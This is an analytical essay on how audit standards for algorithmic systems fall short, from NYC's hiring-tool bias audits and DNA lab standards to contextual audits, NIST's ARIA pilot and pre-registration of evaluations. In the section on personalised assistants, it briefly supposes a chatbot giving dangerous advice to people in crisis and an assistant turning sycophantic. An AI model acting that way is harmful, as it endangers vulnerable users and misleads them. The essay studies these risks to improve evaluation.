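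The researchers advise drafters to write down what each stage of an audit should achieve, then check whether someone could meet the requirements without achieving it. Drafters should specify who does what, the minimum work required, and any step that a later one depends on. For example, a laboratory can't show that its samples represent its cases until it has listed the kinds of case it takes.

Jin and colleagues also want drafters to work with people other than the standard's users. Laboratories prefer flexible wording that suits their existing routines. Defence lawyers would have more reason to ask for complete records and a clear definition of failure.

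More specific wording can prevent an auditor from adapting a test to local conditions. The researchers answer that a standard can let each laboratory set its own error limit, as long as it requires the laboratory to state one that the results could breach. This would be an improvement, but a laboratory that expects a 16 percent error rate could set its limit at 20 percent, just as the hiring vendor could choose a generous tolerance under the European drafts. The main benefit would be that a defence lawyer could ask in court why the laboratory considered 20 percent acceptable.

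### The calculation that New York requires

Local Law 144 is much more specific about the test itself. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), told the City Council that an employer may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

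The department's final rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, sets out how the auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool forwards women at 40 percent of the men's rate complies with the law if it publishes the ratio of 0.40 and meets the other duties. The employer might still lose a discrimination case under a different law.

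Lam and colleagues model their approach on financial auditing. They turn the law into fixed criteria, so that two competent auditors with the same evidence should reach the same opinion. This solves the main problem with ASB 018, because nobody can meet such a criterion merely by "considering" something.

But the criterion for the ratios requires only that an employer disclose them, so both auditors will pass an employer that has disclosed a ratio of 0.40. The law also doesn't require an employer to choose an auditor who checks more than the ratios.

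Even an exact formula leaves the auditor some choices. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer may leave certain periods out of the historical data if it discloses the omission.

### What the calculation leaves out

New York's required audit doesn't examine age or disability. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Such software could have an impact ratio of 1 for sex and race, in which case a New York audit would show no disparity.

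Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This makes sense for very small groups, where one or two decisions can swing the ratio. But 2 percent is only 10 people in a pool of 500 applicants, compared with 200 in a pool of 10,000. Suppose a tool selects 20 percent of 10,000 applicants but only 20 of the 199 in one group. A result that low would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times, yet the auditor could leave the group out. A minimum number of people would be a better cutoff than a percentage.

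Comparing scores at the median can hide what happens at the top of the list. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

Employers who use the same tool may pool their data, as long as each contributes. Suppose ten employers each receive applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Nine select 20 percent of each group, and the tenth selects 20 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5 at the tenth employer, but 0.95 in the pooled data.

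The audit also doesn't test whether the tool works. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that federal civil rights law calls for assessing whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

Even firms that sell these audits criticise the method. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe problems with the data the law relies on and the range of people it covers. Their firm, Eticas, developed software for complying with the law.

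### How employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rule, this means that the employer does at least one of three things:

- It relies on the tool's output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision.

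Suppose two employers buy identical software to score applicants. The first gives the score a weight of 40 percent, and the interview and references 30 percent each. The law covers its tool because the score counts for more than any other factor. The second gives the interview 40 percent, the score 35 and the references 25, and may decide that it needs no audit. The law protects an applicant only at the first company, even if the applicant gets the same score at both.

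These conditions are fairly precise, but the employer applies them to itself. Nobody outside the company can see the weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's conclusion. A provider under the European AI Act often assesses its own system too, but the New York employer also decides whether an assessment is necessary.

### What a missing audit proves

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the published audits. The students searched in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

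Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 (5 percent) had published an audit. Nobody knows how many of the 267 had to publish one, so 5 percent can't be taken as the compliance rate. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, a situation in which outsiders can confirm that some employers comply but can't tell whether the others are breaking the law.

They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The right-hand column below applies the law's terms to each.

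| Why searchers may find nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if the decision is wrong |
| It uses a covered tool but doesn't know about the law | Yes |
| It uses a covered tool and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, because the audit must come first |
| It has an audit of a covered tool but keeps the results private | Yes |
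| It has posted the documents in a place that is hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous |
| It sends the notice to candidates by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |

A missing audit therefore doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, used a biased tool, or used a tool at all. It also doesn't show that the employer has nothing to report. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law.

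The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it reveals little about employers such as warehouses or restaurants. The researchers drew it from a list that included employers already known to have published audits, which would tend to raise the count.

More audits have appeared since. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 audits in 44 reports by early November 2024. But we still can't tell from this collection what proportion of covered employers had complied.

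### Why the published ratios look so good

The audits that Wright and colleagues collected contain 386 impact ratios, and only nine are below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Employers left out a further 20 percent of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omissions affected indigenous people.

The tools may have been mostly fair by this measure, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. The researchers also knew of one employer that had removed a report with low ratios for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

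Employers have a clear reason to hold back bad results. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues calculate as at most $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a federal discrimination case that costs much more, so a company may find it cheaper to risk the fine. The interviews and incentives suggest that employers publish selectively, but they don't prove it, because the unpublished audits aren't available for comparison.

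Wright and colleagues would extend the law to every tool that turns jobseekers' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives the result, and would require employers to file their reports in one public repository. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an "arbitrary and blunt" one. The order of these reforms matters because, if the city introduced a minimum but still let employers decide whether the law covered them, those with low ratios would have another reason to decide that it did not.

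### Enforcement and the changes of 2026

The State Comptroller, New York's chief financial auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or the help of the city's technology office.

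This result is discouraging for a law that specifies its calculation so exactly. A precise requirement helps only if the people who enforce it check the documents against it. However, the Comptroller called the 17 problems potential, so they may not all be violations.

The department mostly waited for complaints, and few complaints could reach it. The city's helpline misrouted 75 percent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about hiring tools. A rejected applicant may not know that a tool was involved, especially if the employer sent no notice. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised better complaint handling, staff training, and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

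Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research division. The department's priorities include algorithmic decision-making, and the law firm advises companies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions. In autumn 2026, Levine presented an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

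Better enforcement could force more employers to publish their impact ratios, but it wouldn't set a minimum acceptable ratio. Jobseekers depend on discrimination law for that, and the federal government is trying to abandon the doctrine of disparate impact, on which the impact ratio is based. If it succeeds, employers that publish a low ratio will be less likely to face consequences, at least from federal agencies.

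Since January 2026, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act have prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An Illinois employer can therefore break the law by using a biased tool, whereas New York's Local Law 144 prohibits the use of unaudited tools.

### Audit washing

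ASB 018 lets a weak test pass because words such as "address" and "sufficient" require so little. Local Law 144 leaves less room for a weak calculation, but a careful auditor may examine only selection rates by sex and race and miss that the tool rejects everyone over 55. Making a standard more specific prevents weak tests from passing, but it can also lead auditors to miss serious problems if the drafters specify what is easiest to calculate.

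Both weaknesses can lead to *audit washing*, the use of an inadequate audit to make a system look acceptable. A laboratory can truthfully state that it complied with ASB 018, or an employer can truthfully advertise that an independent auditor has tested its tool for bias, and people can still wrongly conclude that the system must be reliable or fair.

Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to the police, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" by a method associated with the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim concerned how well the software matches faces, not the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had obtained the photographs, which led to lawsuits and official action in several places.

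The same kind of test report can lend a result undeserved credibility or expose its weakness, depending on how closely the audience reads it. In *Anderson*, compliance with standards counted as one point in favour of the DNA evidence. The judges in *Ortiz* and *Johnston* compared the samples with the range the laboratory had tested, and excluded the evidence.

### What an imperfect audit still reveals

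Defenders of imperfect standards can reply that even these standards produce new evidence. Without New York's reports, outsiders would not know that analysts had underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 samples. Wright and colleagues criticize Local Law 144 but credit it with making some employers measure results, discuss what their tools do and consider whether they need those tools. This can happen even if no jobseeker reads an audit.

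Experience outside the United States supports part of this reply. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) count fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They state that every evaluation Eticas carried out in these regions found something to improve. Eticas sells evaluations, so it benefits from this claim, but the people affected are unlikely to have been better off with no evaluations over that decade.

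Eticas audited a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children for the risk of harm to their welfare, and found that in practice it detected poverty. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but nobody released it. The findings appeared in a paper six years later, which did not name the country. The audit had produced important evidence that parents and lawyers there could not use.

The reply is therefore stronger for the DNA reports than for the hiring audits. Maryland's laboratory called its error rates "as expected", but it reported them, so a defence lawyer can question an expert witness about the 16 percent. New York's employers could choose which ratios to publish. Someone who assumed the 377 good ratios out of 386 were representative of the market might trust hiring tools more than someone who had seen no audits.

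## Which harms does a standard written in advance miss, and can it be repaired?

Better drafting could have prevented much of what went wrong under ASB 018 and Local Law 144. But even a precise standard, applied correctly by an honest auditor, can miss a harm, because its authors cannot foresee every place where people will use the system.

### What a specification leaves out

Computer scientists learn to describe a program by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it. This habit, called *abstraction*, lets them reuse the same code for many tasks. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that abstraction fails for fairness, because fairness is a property of a whole institution, such as a court or an employer, and the software is only one part of it.

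The main example is software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Its developer might guarantee that the racial disparity stays below some limit with certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. But the software only advises the judge, and judges don't follow such advice consistently.

Suppose the tool recommends detention for 30 of 100 defendants in each of two groups. The judge follows every recommendation for the first group but releases 10 of the 30 in the second, because she finds them more trustworthy. The court then detains 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, while the tool still meets its criterion exactly. An auditor would notice the gap only by looking at the judge's decisions.

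The people who use a system can also make it less harmful than it looks. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a child-welfare tool whose recommendations caseworkers followed selectively. By doing so, they reduced some of the racial bias, so audits of the tool alone overstated that bias.

Moving a system to a new place causes a different problem, which Selbst and colleagues call the *portability trap*. Even two courts can differ enough that a tool designed for one is unfair in the other. The paper cites an anthropologist's study of French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or how people there metered and paid for electricity. Laboratory tests in France would probably have found nothing wrong with the equipment.

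A new system can also change the setting it enters. The questionnaire behind COMPAS asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. Defendants who guess the purpose of the question have a reason to lie, and if they do, the score is based on answers unlike those the developer assumed. At sentencing, a score for dangerousness may lead judges to give danger more weight than rehabilitation, which has no score.

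Such gaps can begin before anyone writes code. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) read the documents inviting companies to build a system for the Dutch public employment service that matches jobseekers with vacancies. Six of the 17 documents described what the system should do. They promised better search results but set no metric or minimum performance, required no comparison between groups of jobseekers, and did not mention discrimination law. Caseworkers could report poor matches, but it was unclear whether they would learn why the system had suggested those matches. Jobseekers had no specified way to complain.

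An auditor using these documents as the standard would have had no grounds to object to a system that worked badly for older jobseekers. The system did not exist yet, so the study could only predict harm. The service may have a general complaints office, but the documents did not connect it to the new system.

### When the quality depends on the use

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. Roughly, a system is *robust* if its performance stays stable when conditions change. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can test for robustness without first specifying what must be robust and what it must be robust to.

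"Of what" means the aspect of performance that has to stay stable. A filter that selects videos for children should keep its precision high, because showing one violent video is worse than blocking several harmless ones. A shop that uses software to spot shoplifters may care more about recall, if it would rather check some false alarms than miss thieves. If poor lighting halved the shoplifting detector's recall but left its precision unchanged, an auditor who tracked only precision would call the detector robust.

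"To what" means the changes the system has to withstand. A self-driving car needs protection against *adversarial attacks*, in which somebody manipulates the input to cause a mistake. An epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may not face attackers, but needs a model that still works when a new variant appears.

The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of systems that detect disease in medical images. Both systems are neural networks of the same general type. Both studies measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than one without it. The tests have little else in common:

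| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Microscope slides of tissue | Chest X-rays |
| Change to withstand | Deliberate manipulation of the images | Patients unlike those in the training data |
| Test | Six kinds of attack, each at three strengths | Training on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, then testing on American ones |
| Measure | AUROC before and after, and the share of attacks that succeed | AUROC before and after |

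A tuberculosis system could withstand all six attacks and still fail on American patients. For either system, either test would meet a general standard that required only "a robustness test". However, the researchers' choice of different tests doesn't show that each system needed just one, and a hospital would probably want both.

European standard-setters have received conflicting instructions on how specific to be. The Commission's research service asked for a small number of horizontal requirements that would also be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible. The Commission's formal request was more practical, asking that a standard that can't cover every purpose at least offer providers a range of technical options and guidance on applying them.

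Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered scheme to do this:

1. Horizontal standards define common terms, principles and the minimum evidence.
2. Standards for each sector list its particular risks, the disturbances that can arise at each stage of development, and ways to reduce them.
3. A public repository links these risks to current tests, metrics and benchmarks, and explains the limitations of each. The European standards bodies maintain it, and providers can propose new methods and share their experience.
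4. *Regulatory sandboxes*, which are trials that a public authority supervises under realistic conditions, reveal problems that the benchmarks miss.

For the tuberculosis system, the first layer might define robustness. The second might require a test on patients from every country where the provider sells the system, and the third might name a suitable collection of X-rays. If a better collection appeared, the standards bodies could recommend it without spending years rewriting the standard.

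The scheme has two weak points. Providers would supply much of the repository's content, and they have a reason to recommend tests their own products pass. Somebody would still have to decide how far the AUROC may fall, and the paper calls for guidance on such thresholds but doesn't suggest any.

### When the test differs from real use

Auditors often use existing or artificial data because real data is expensive and may reveal private information. Harvey and colleagues propose a *contextual audit*, which examines one specific use of a system and produces the test inputs the way its users do. Before measuring anything, the auditors watch and interview users, read the system's documentation and history, and answer five questions:

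1. What does the system record, and what does it infer from the record?
2. How do people make these things readable for the system?
3. How do people establish the correct answer, and how did they do so in the past?
4. What assumptions does that "correct" answer contain?
5. How could those assumptions cause harm in this use?

The researchers tried the method on motion capture, which records how people move. Cameras track markers on a person's suit, and software infers the position of the skeleton underneath. Animators use it to make video-game characters move naturally, but it also supports physiotherapy and workplace safety monitoring, where an error could hurt someone. The researchers suspected that motion capture might work less well for some bodies, because much of the underlying data came from a small number of thin male corpses.

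The researchers spent a day in training at a New York University studio and learned that the staff judged the measurements by eye. If a figure on the screen had a stretched neck or a twisted arm, the staff recalibrated the cameras. Otherwise they trusted the system, so an error too small to see would have gone unnoticed. The researchers therefore decided to check body measurements such as height and shoulder width, and to compare the results by body size, sex and time.

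Over two weeks, the researchers measured 24 people with both the cameras and a tape measure. Twelve came back about a month later for a second session. Neither method gives an indisputably correct answer. Shoulder width, for instance, can mean the distance between bones inside the body or between points on the skin. The researchers therefore borrowed the idea of *symmetry* from the sociology of science: they examined the assumptions behind both methods in the same way and treated neither as the truth.

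The two methods disagreed more about shoulder width for people with narrow shoulders, and more about height for tall people. Among people of the same height, the disagreement about height grew with body mass index. The researchers found no significant difference between men and women. The next auditor can't tell from a disagreement which method is wrong, but can use it to decide what to check.

Harvey and colleagues rightly call these results exploratory. They counted a measurement as reliable if a statistical test found no significant effect, but with 11 men and 13 women, such a test can easily miss a real difference. No participant used a mobility aid. The researchers placed the markers themselves and were not expert users, so the results partly reflect their own skill. The study shows how observing users can guide the choice of measurements, but it did not compare the method with an ordinary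 audit, so it can't show that a contextual audit finds more harm.

The US government has tried a larger test of AI in realistic use. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot evaluation, which NIST published in November 2025. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios, including meal planning and handling television spoilers. The evaluation combined model tests, attempts to make the model misbehave, and field testing. Assessors then labelled the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires.

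NIST combined the results in an index of *contextual robustness*, its term for a system's ability to keep performing well in a variety of real settings, taking into account what users expect. *Branching Out* (2025) explains the index's branching structure, called a measurement tree, which lets readers see what produced the overall result. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not designed for oversight or certification, so an auditor could borrow its methods but would have to find a pass mark elsewhere.

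### When the harm develops over many conversations

An AI assistant that remembers its users adapts to them, so an auditor who opens a new account and sends one question tests a version that regular users no longer see. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems*, Cha (2026) argues that many audits wrongly assume that auditors can define harm without observing real use, that members of a group experience harm in the same way, and that harm stays the same over time.

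Longer tests are enough to detect some of these harms. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 replies to people in crisis. A test of single replies would find a rate of 0.1 percent. But someone who receives 200 replies has an 18 percent chance of getting dangerous advice at least once if the risk is the same each time, and a higher chance if the risk grows as the chatbot adapts. Cha cites suicides after prolonged chatbot use as a kind of harm that standard tests may miss. Nobody disputes that this is harm, so an auditor can write an ordinary criterion for it and test conversations of 200 replies with the chatbot's memory switched on.

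Cha focuses mainly on *experiential harms*, which people recognise from their own negative reaction. For example, an assistant that learns about a user's background might start recommending traditional dishes. One user may like this while another from the same community finds it stereotyped, so a single criterion for the whole group would be wrong for one of them. The first user may also come to agree with the second after learning more about stereotypes.

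Cha objects that the obvious remedy, having the assistant learn what each person dislikes, would burden people unequally. People whose views match the system's defaults would rarely need to correct it, while others would have to sit through more unpleasant replies and reveal more personal information in correcting them.

Cha suggests letting users mark a reply as harmful during the conversation and, if they want, explain why. They could also read how people with similar experiences had described a harm, then adopt, change or reject the description. Taking part would be optional, and the marks would influence later replies to that user. Cha contrasts this with existing audits, which mostly send their findings to developers and don't guarantee any improvement for the people who reported the harm.

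Nobody has tested this proposal, and it isn't clear how a system could fail an audit if each user defines harm differently. Cha acknowledges that disagreement and change make evaluation harder, and that companies could ignore the reports or others could misuse them. A user might also mark every disagreement with the assistant as harmful, and an assistant that complied would become sycophantic.

An auditor could instead check whether the company responds to users' marks. A hypothetical criterion might read: "After a user marks a stereotype as harmful, at most 2 of the next 100 relevant replies to that user shall repeat it." This lets the user define harm but gives the auditor something to count. The auditor would still have to judge which replies are relevant and would need access to private conversations.

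### When the standard comes from somewhere else

Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe what happens when people in Africa, Asia and Latin America use systems that developers tested for other populations. Their evidence calls for some caution. It comes mostly from the work of their own organisation, Eticas, which sells audits, and they urge funders to make independent evaluation a condition of grants. Galdon Clavell is also president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Outsiders can't check findings from unpublished audits.

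Language is the simplest problem. Most benchmarks are in English and a few other widely used languages, and they are scarce or don't exist for most African languages and for regional varieties of Spanish and Portuguese. A system can therefore pass every test available to the auditor and still misunderstand the people who use it. Three academic audits in India found that commercial services for analysing faces or speech performed much worse on Indian users than on Western benchmarks.

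The Latin American child-welfare system that turned out to detect poverty shows how a good score on a standard metric can mislead. Its AUROC was 0.94, but only about 3 in 1,000 children experienced the event it predicted, which was entering a protection programme that involves separation from the family. At the alert threshold, the model detected 73 percent of these cases.

The paper's figures allow a rough calculation. In a population of 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated from their families. If alerts go to the 5 percent with the highest scores, 5,000 children receive one, including 219 of the 300. The system misses the other 81. Only about 4 percent of the children with an alert would be separated, although some of the others may need help too. The system would easily have met a criterion of "AUROC of at least 0.9".

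The choice of event was also questionable. The developers tested five possible signs that a child's rights were at risk and chose separation because the model could predict it best. Children in serious danger counted as safe if the agency had never noticed them. The developers also left children aged 16 and 17, and those without information about their parents, out of training and testing, but the finished system scored them anyway.

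Comparing groups would not necessarily have revealed who was missing from the data. The model rated citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many foreign children had no national identification number, so they were probably underrepresented in the data, and their lower rate does not necessarily mean they were safer. An auditor who saw only the ratio might have recommended fewer alerts for citizens, when the real need was to find the foreign children.

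Eticas also audited Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition is likely to worsen. The audit used 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39 for whom the model predicted death in hospital, the prediction was right for 68 percent of the men and 39 percent of the women. The model also missed deaths more often among women of this age than the audit's limits allowed.

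The limits were ratios of 0.8, the figure in the American four-fifths rule, and 1.25, which is 1 divided by 0.8. So even an audit for Brazilian hospitals used a threshold that matches a rule of thumb for hiring in the United States. It may be a sensible limit for missed deaths, but that would need its own justification.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose evaluating what happens to people as well as what the model predicts. They want auditors to collect data on outcomes, include people missing from official records, and work with local experts and affected communities. The auditors should also examine the surrounding institutions, since a landslide warning is useless if nobody can relay it to the village.

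Eticas tried a lighter version with GIZ, Germany's development agency, in 13 assessments across Africa and the Asia-Pacific region between 2022 and 2026. The development teams shared code, data and documents. Many of the systems were at an early stage, so the advice was often easy to follow. For software that estimates coffee harvests in Uganda, for example, the advice was to include more balanced data on men and women and to anonymise farmers' records before publication. The paper fairly calls this proof that evaluation is feasible with modest means, but it doesn't report whether farmers or villagers were better off afterwards.

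### When the system works as intended

All these repairs assume that a system has an acceptable purpose. Suppose an employer buys software that predicts which workers will join a trade union so that it can get rid of them. The software is accurate, makes equally few mistakes about men and women, and works in every language the workers speak. Meeting each of these criteria makes the software more harmful, and a contextual audit might add to the harm by helping the vendor improve it further.

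*Fairness Across Fields* (2026) reports that scholars in the humanities call for *ethical refusal*, which includes asking whether some technologies should exist. Selbst and colleagues want developers to ask this first. If software would help decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial, they would compare it with the existing human procedure and with policies that make the software unnecessary, such as releasing people accused of non-violent crimes by default. The developer doesn't always have the final say, because a law may require the software.

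A system's purpose can also change after the audit. A local government might introduce risk scores to release more defendants, and its successor might use the same scores to keep more of them in jail, with no change to the code or the audit results.

An auditor can at least check whether the operator keeps to the declared purpose. In Buenos Aires, the law allowed a face-recognition system to search only for people on a list of fugitives. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that experts who examined the system on a court's orders found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. A judge declared the system unconstitutional in 2022. With access to the search log, an auditor could have tested a criterion such as "no searches for people not on the list".

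But if the law had allowed the police to search for every demonstrator, the same log would have passed. Legislators, courts and voters should decide whether the police have that power. A standard can help them by requiring the operator to publish the system's purpose and the alternatives it considered, but it can't replace their decision. In the AI Act, for example, legislators banned some uses outright instead of setting performance requirements for them.

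### What a closer fit costs

The repairs for the four technical gaps are at different stages, and none has yet been shown to reduce harm:

| Repair | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Layered standards with a public repository | Proposed |
| Contextual audit | Tried on motion capture with 24 people |
| Evaluation in realistic use | Tried by NIST on seven applications, without a pass mark |
| User reports that shape a personalised assistant | Proposed |
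| Assessments adapted to local conditions | Tried on 13 systems, with unknown effects on the people affected |

Studying each use separately takes time. The motion-capture researchers needed a day of training and two weeks of measurements to study one use at one studio. A vendor whose hiring tool runs at 40 companies would struggle to pay for 40 such studies.

Local tests also have less data. Suppose the tool recommends about 80 percent of qualified applicants, and each of the 40 companies has 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women. If the auditor combines all the companies, the margin of error on the gap between men and women is about 2 percentage points, compared with 11 at a single company. The combined audit gives a precise average, but that average could hide one company where the tool works badly for women. Auditing that company separately would measure its own gap, but not precisely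 enough to reliably distinguish a gap of 5 points from no gap.

The third drawback is that results are harder to compare. If one vendor tests its tool on job applications from nurses and another on applications from lawyers, a hospital can't easily tell which tool is better. Brundage and colleagues want audits to be consistent with each other and flexible enough for new technology, but these aims can conflict.

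However, a shared metric doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable either. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, shows that "accuracy" can refer to classifying users' requests, answering factual questions or following explicit rules. Accuracy is always the number of correct answers divided by all answers, but a score of 90 percent means something different in each case, so giving up the comparison loses less than it appears to.

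A reasonable compromise is a small set of tests that everyone runs, plus further tests for each use. Every hiring vendor could report the share of qualified applicants its tool recommends, using the same definition of "qualified". Each employer would then check whom its recruiters contact. Buyers could compare vendors on the common test, and the employer's check could reveal the harm that arises when recruiters read only the first page. Employers with similar jobs and ways of working could combine their data to reduce the margin of error.

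The most serious objection to flexible criteria is that they help the audited company choose a test it will pass. Suppose there are ten defensible tests, and a poor system has a 20 percent chance of passing each. If the results are independent, it has an 89 percent chance of passing at least one. Real tests overlap, so the chance would be lower, but the company can try them all in private and publish the best result. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this with *p-hacking*, in which researchers repeat their analysis in different ways until something looks significant. A company can look for a favourable metric, or keep the metric fixed and look for a favourable way of dividing people into groups.

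### How to limit the choice of a favourable test

Pre-registration removes some of this freedom. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that evaluators register the conditions for success, the types of harm, the sampling method and the lowest failure rate the test should be able to detect. Registering that rate prevents exaggerated claims. If 300 tests produce no failure, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

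The best evidence that registration matters comes from medicine, where journal editors made it a condition of publication in 2005. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart disease trials, in which the share reporting a positive result fell from 57 percent before mandatory registration to 8 percent after it. Other changes in research may explain part of the fall, but its size suggests that researchers had previously been too free to choose which results to emphasise.

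AI evaluators have only begun to set their analysis plans in advance. Harvey and colleagues registered their plan before analysing the motion-capture data. In its pilot, NIST waited until after testing to decide how individual results would count towards the quality it wanted to measure. NIST says evaluators can decide this at the design stage in future.

Registration has to cover technical details as well as the metric. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two language models. They found that implementation details not visible in the published numbers could produce the audit's conclusions. None of their results qualified as confirmed when they applied six checks. This is a small case study, but it gives auditors a good reason to publish their code along with the plan.

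A vendor could still run every test in secret and then register the one it passed. To prevent this, the auditor could choose the test from the sector's accepted list, or draw one at random after the vendor has submitted the system. The vendor would then need a system that passes most of the tests on the list.

Publishing the reasons for a choice also limits it, because outsiders can then challenge it. If a hiring vendor had to publish its bias profile, a trade union could ask why it tested only nurses when half its customers hire lawyers. Publishing the audit itself matters for the same reason. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the published audit of Robot Laura informed the system's operator and a regional policy programme, which the unreleased child-welfare report could not do. A challenge can work only if a regulator or customer is able to reject a weak reason.

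Standard-setters can use incident reports to add harms that nobody foresaw. Suppose six hospitals report that a tuberculosis system misreads images from portable X-ray machines. The body that maintains the medical standard could add these machines to the list of conditions that providers have to test. Later audits would include them, and earlier certificates would show which version of the list the auditor had used. Several laws already require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but a report doesn't automatically change a standard. The repository that Tamponi and colleagues propose could link incident reports to revisions of the standard.

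This repair works only after somebody has been harmed and recognised the cause. A hospital can discover a wrong diagnosis by comparing it with later tests, but a rejected jobseeker may never learn that software was involved. The foreign children whom the child-welfare system overlooked were also unlikely to report it. To find such cases, auditors have to look for people who are missing from both the data and the complaints, for example by asking schools and community groups which children the agency doesn't know about.
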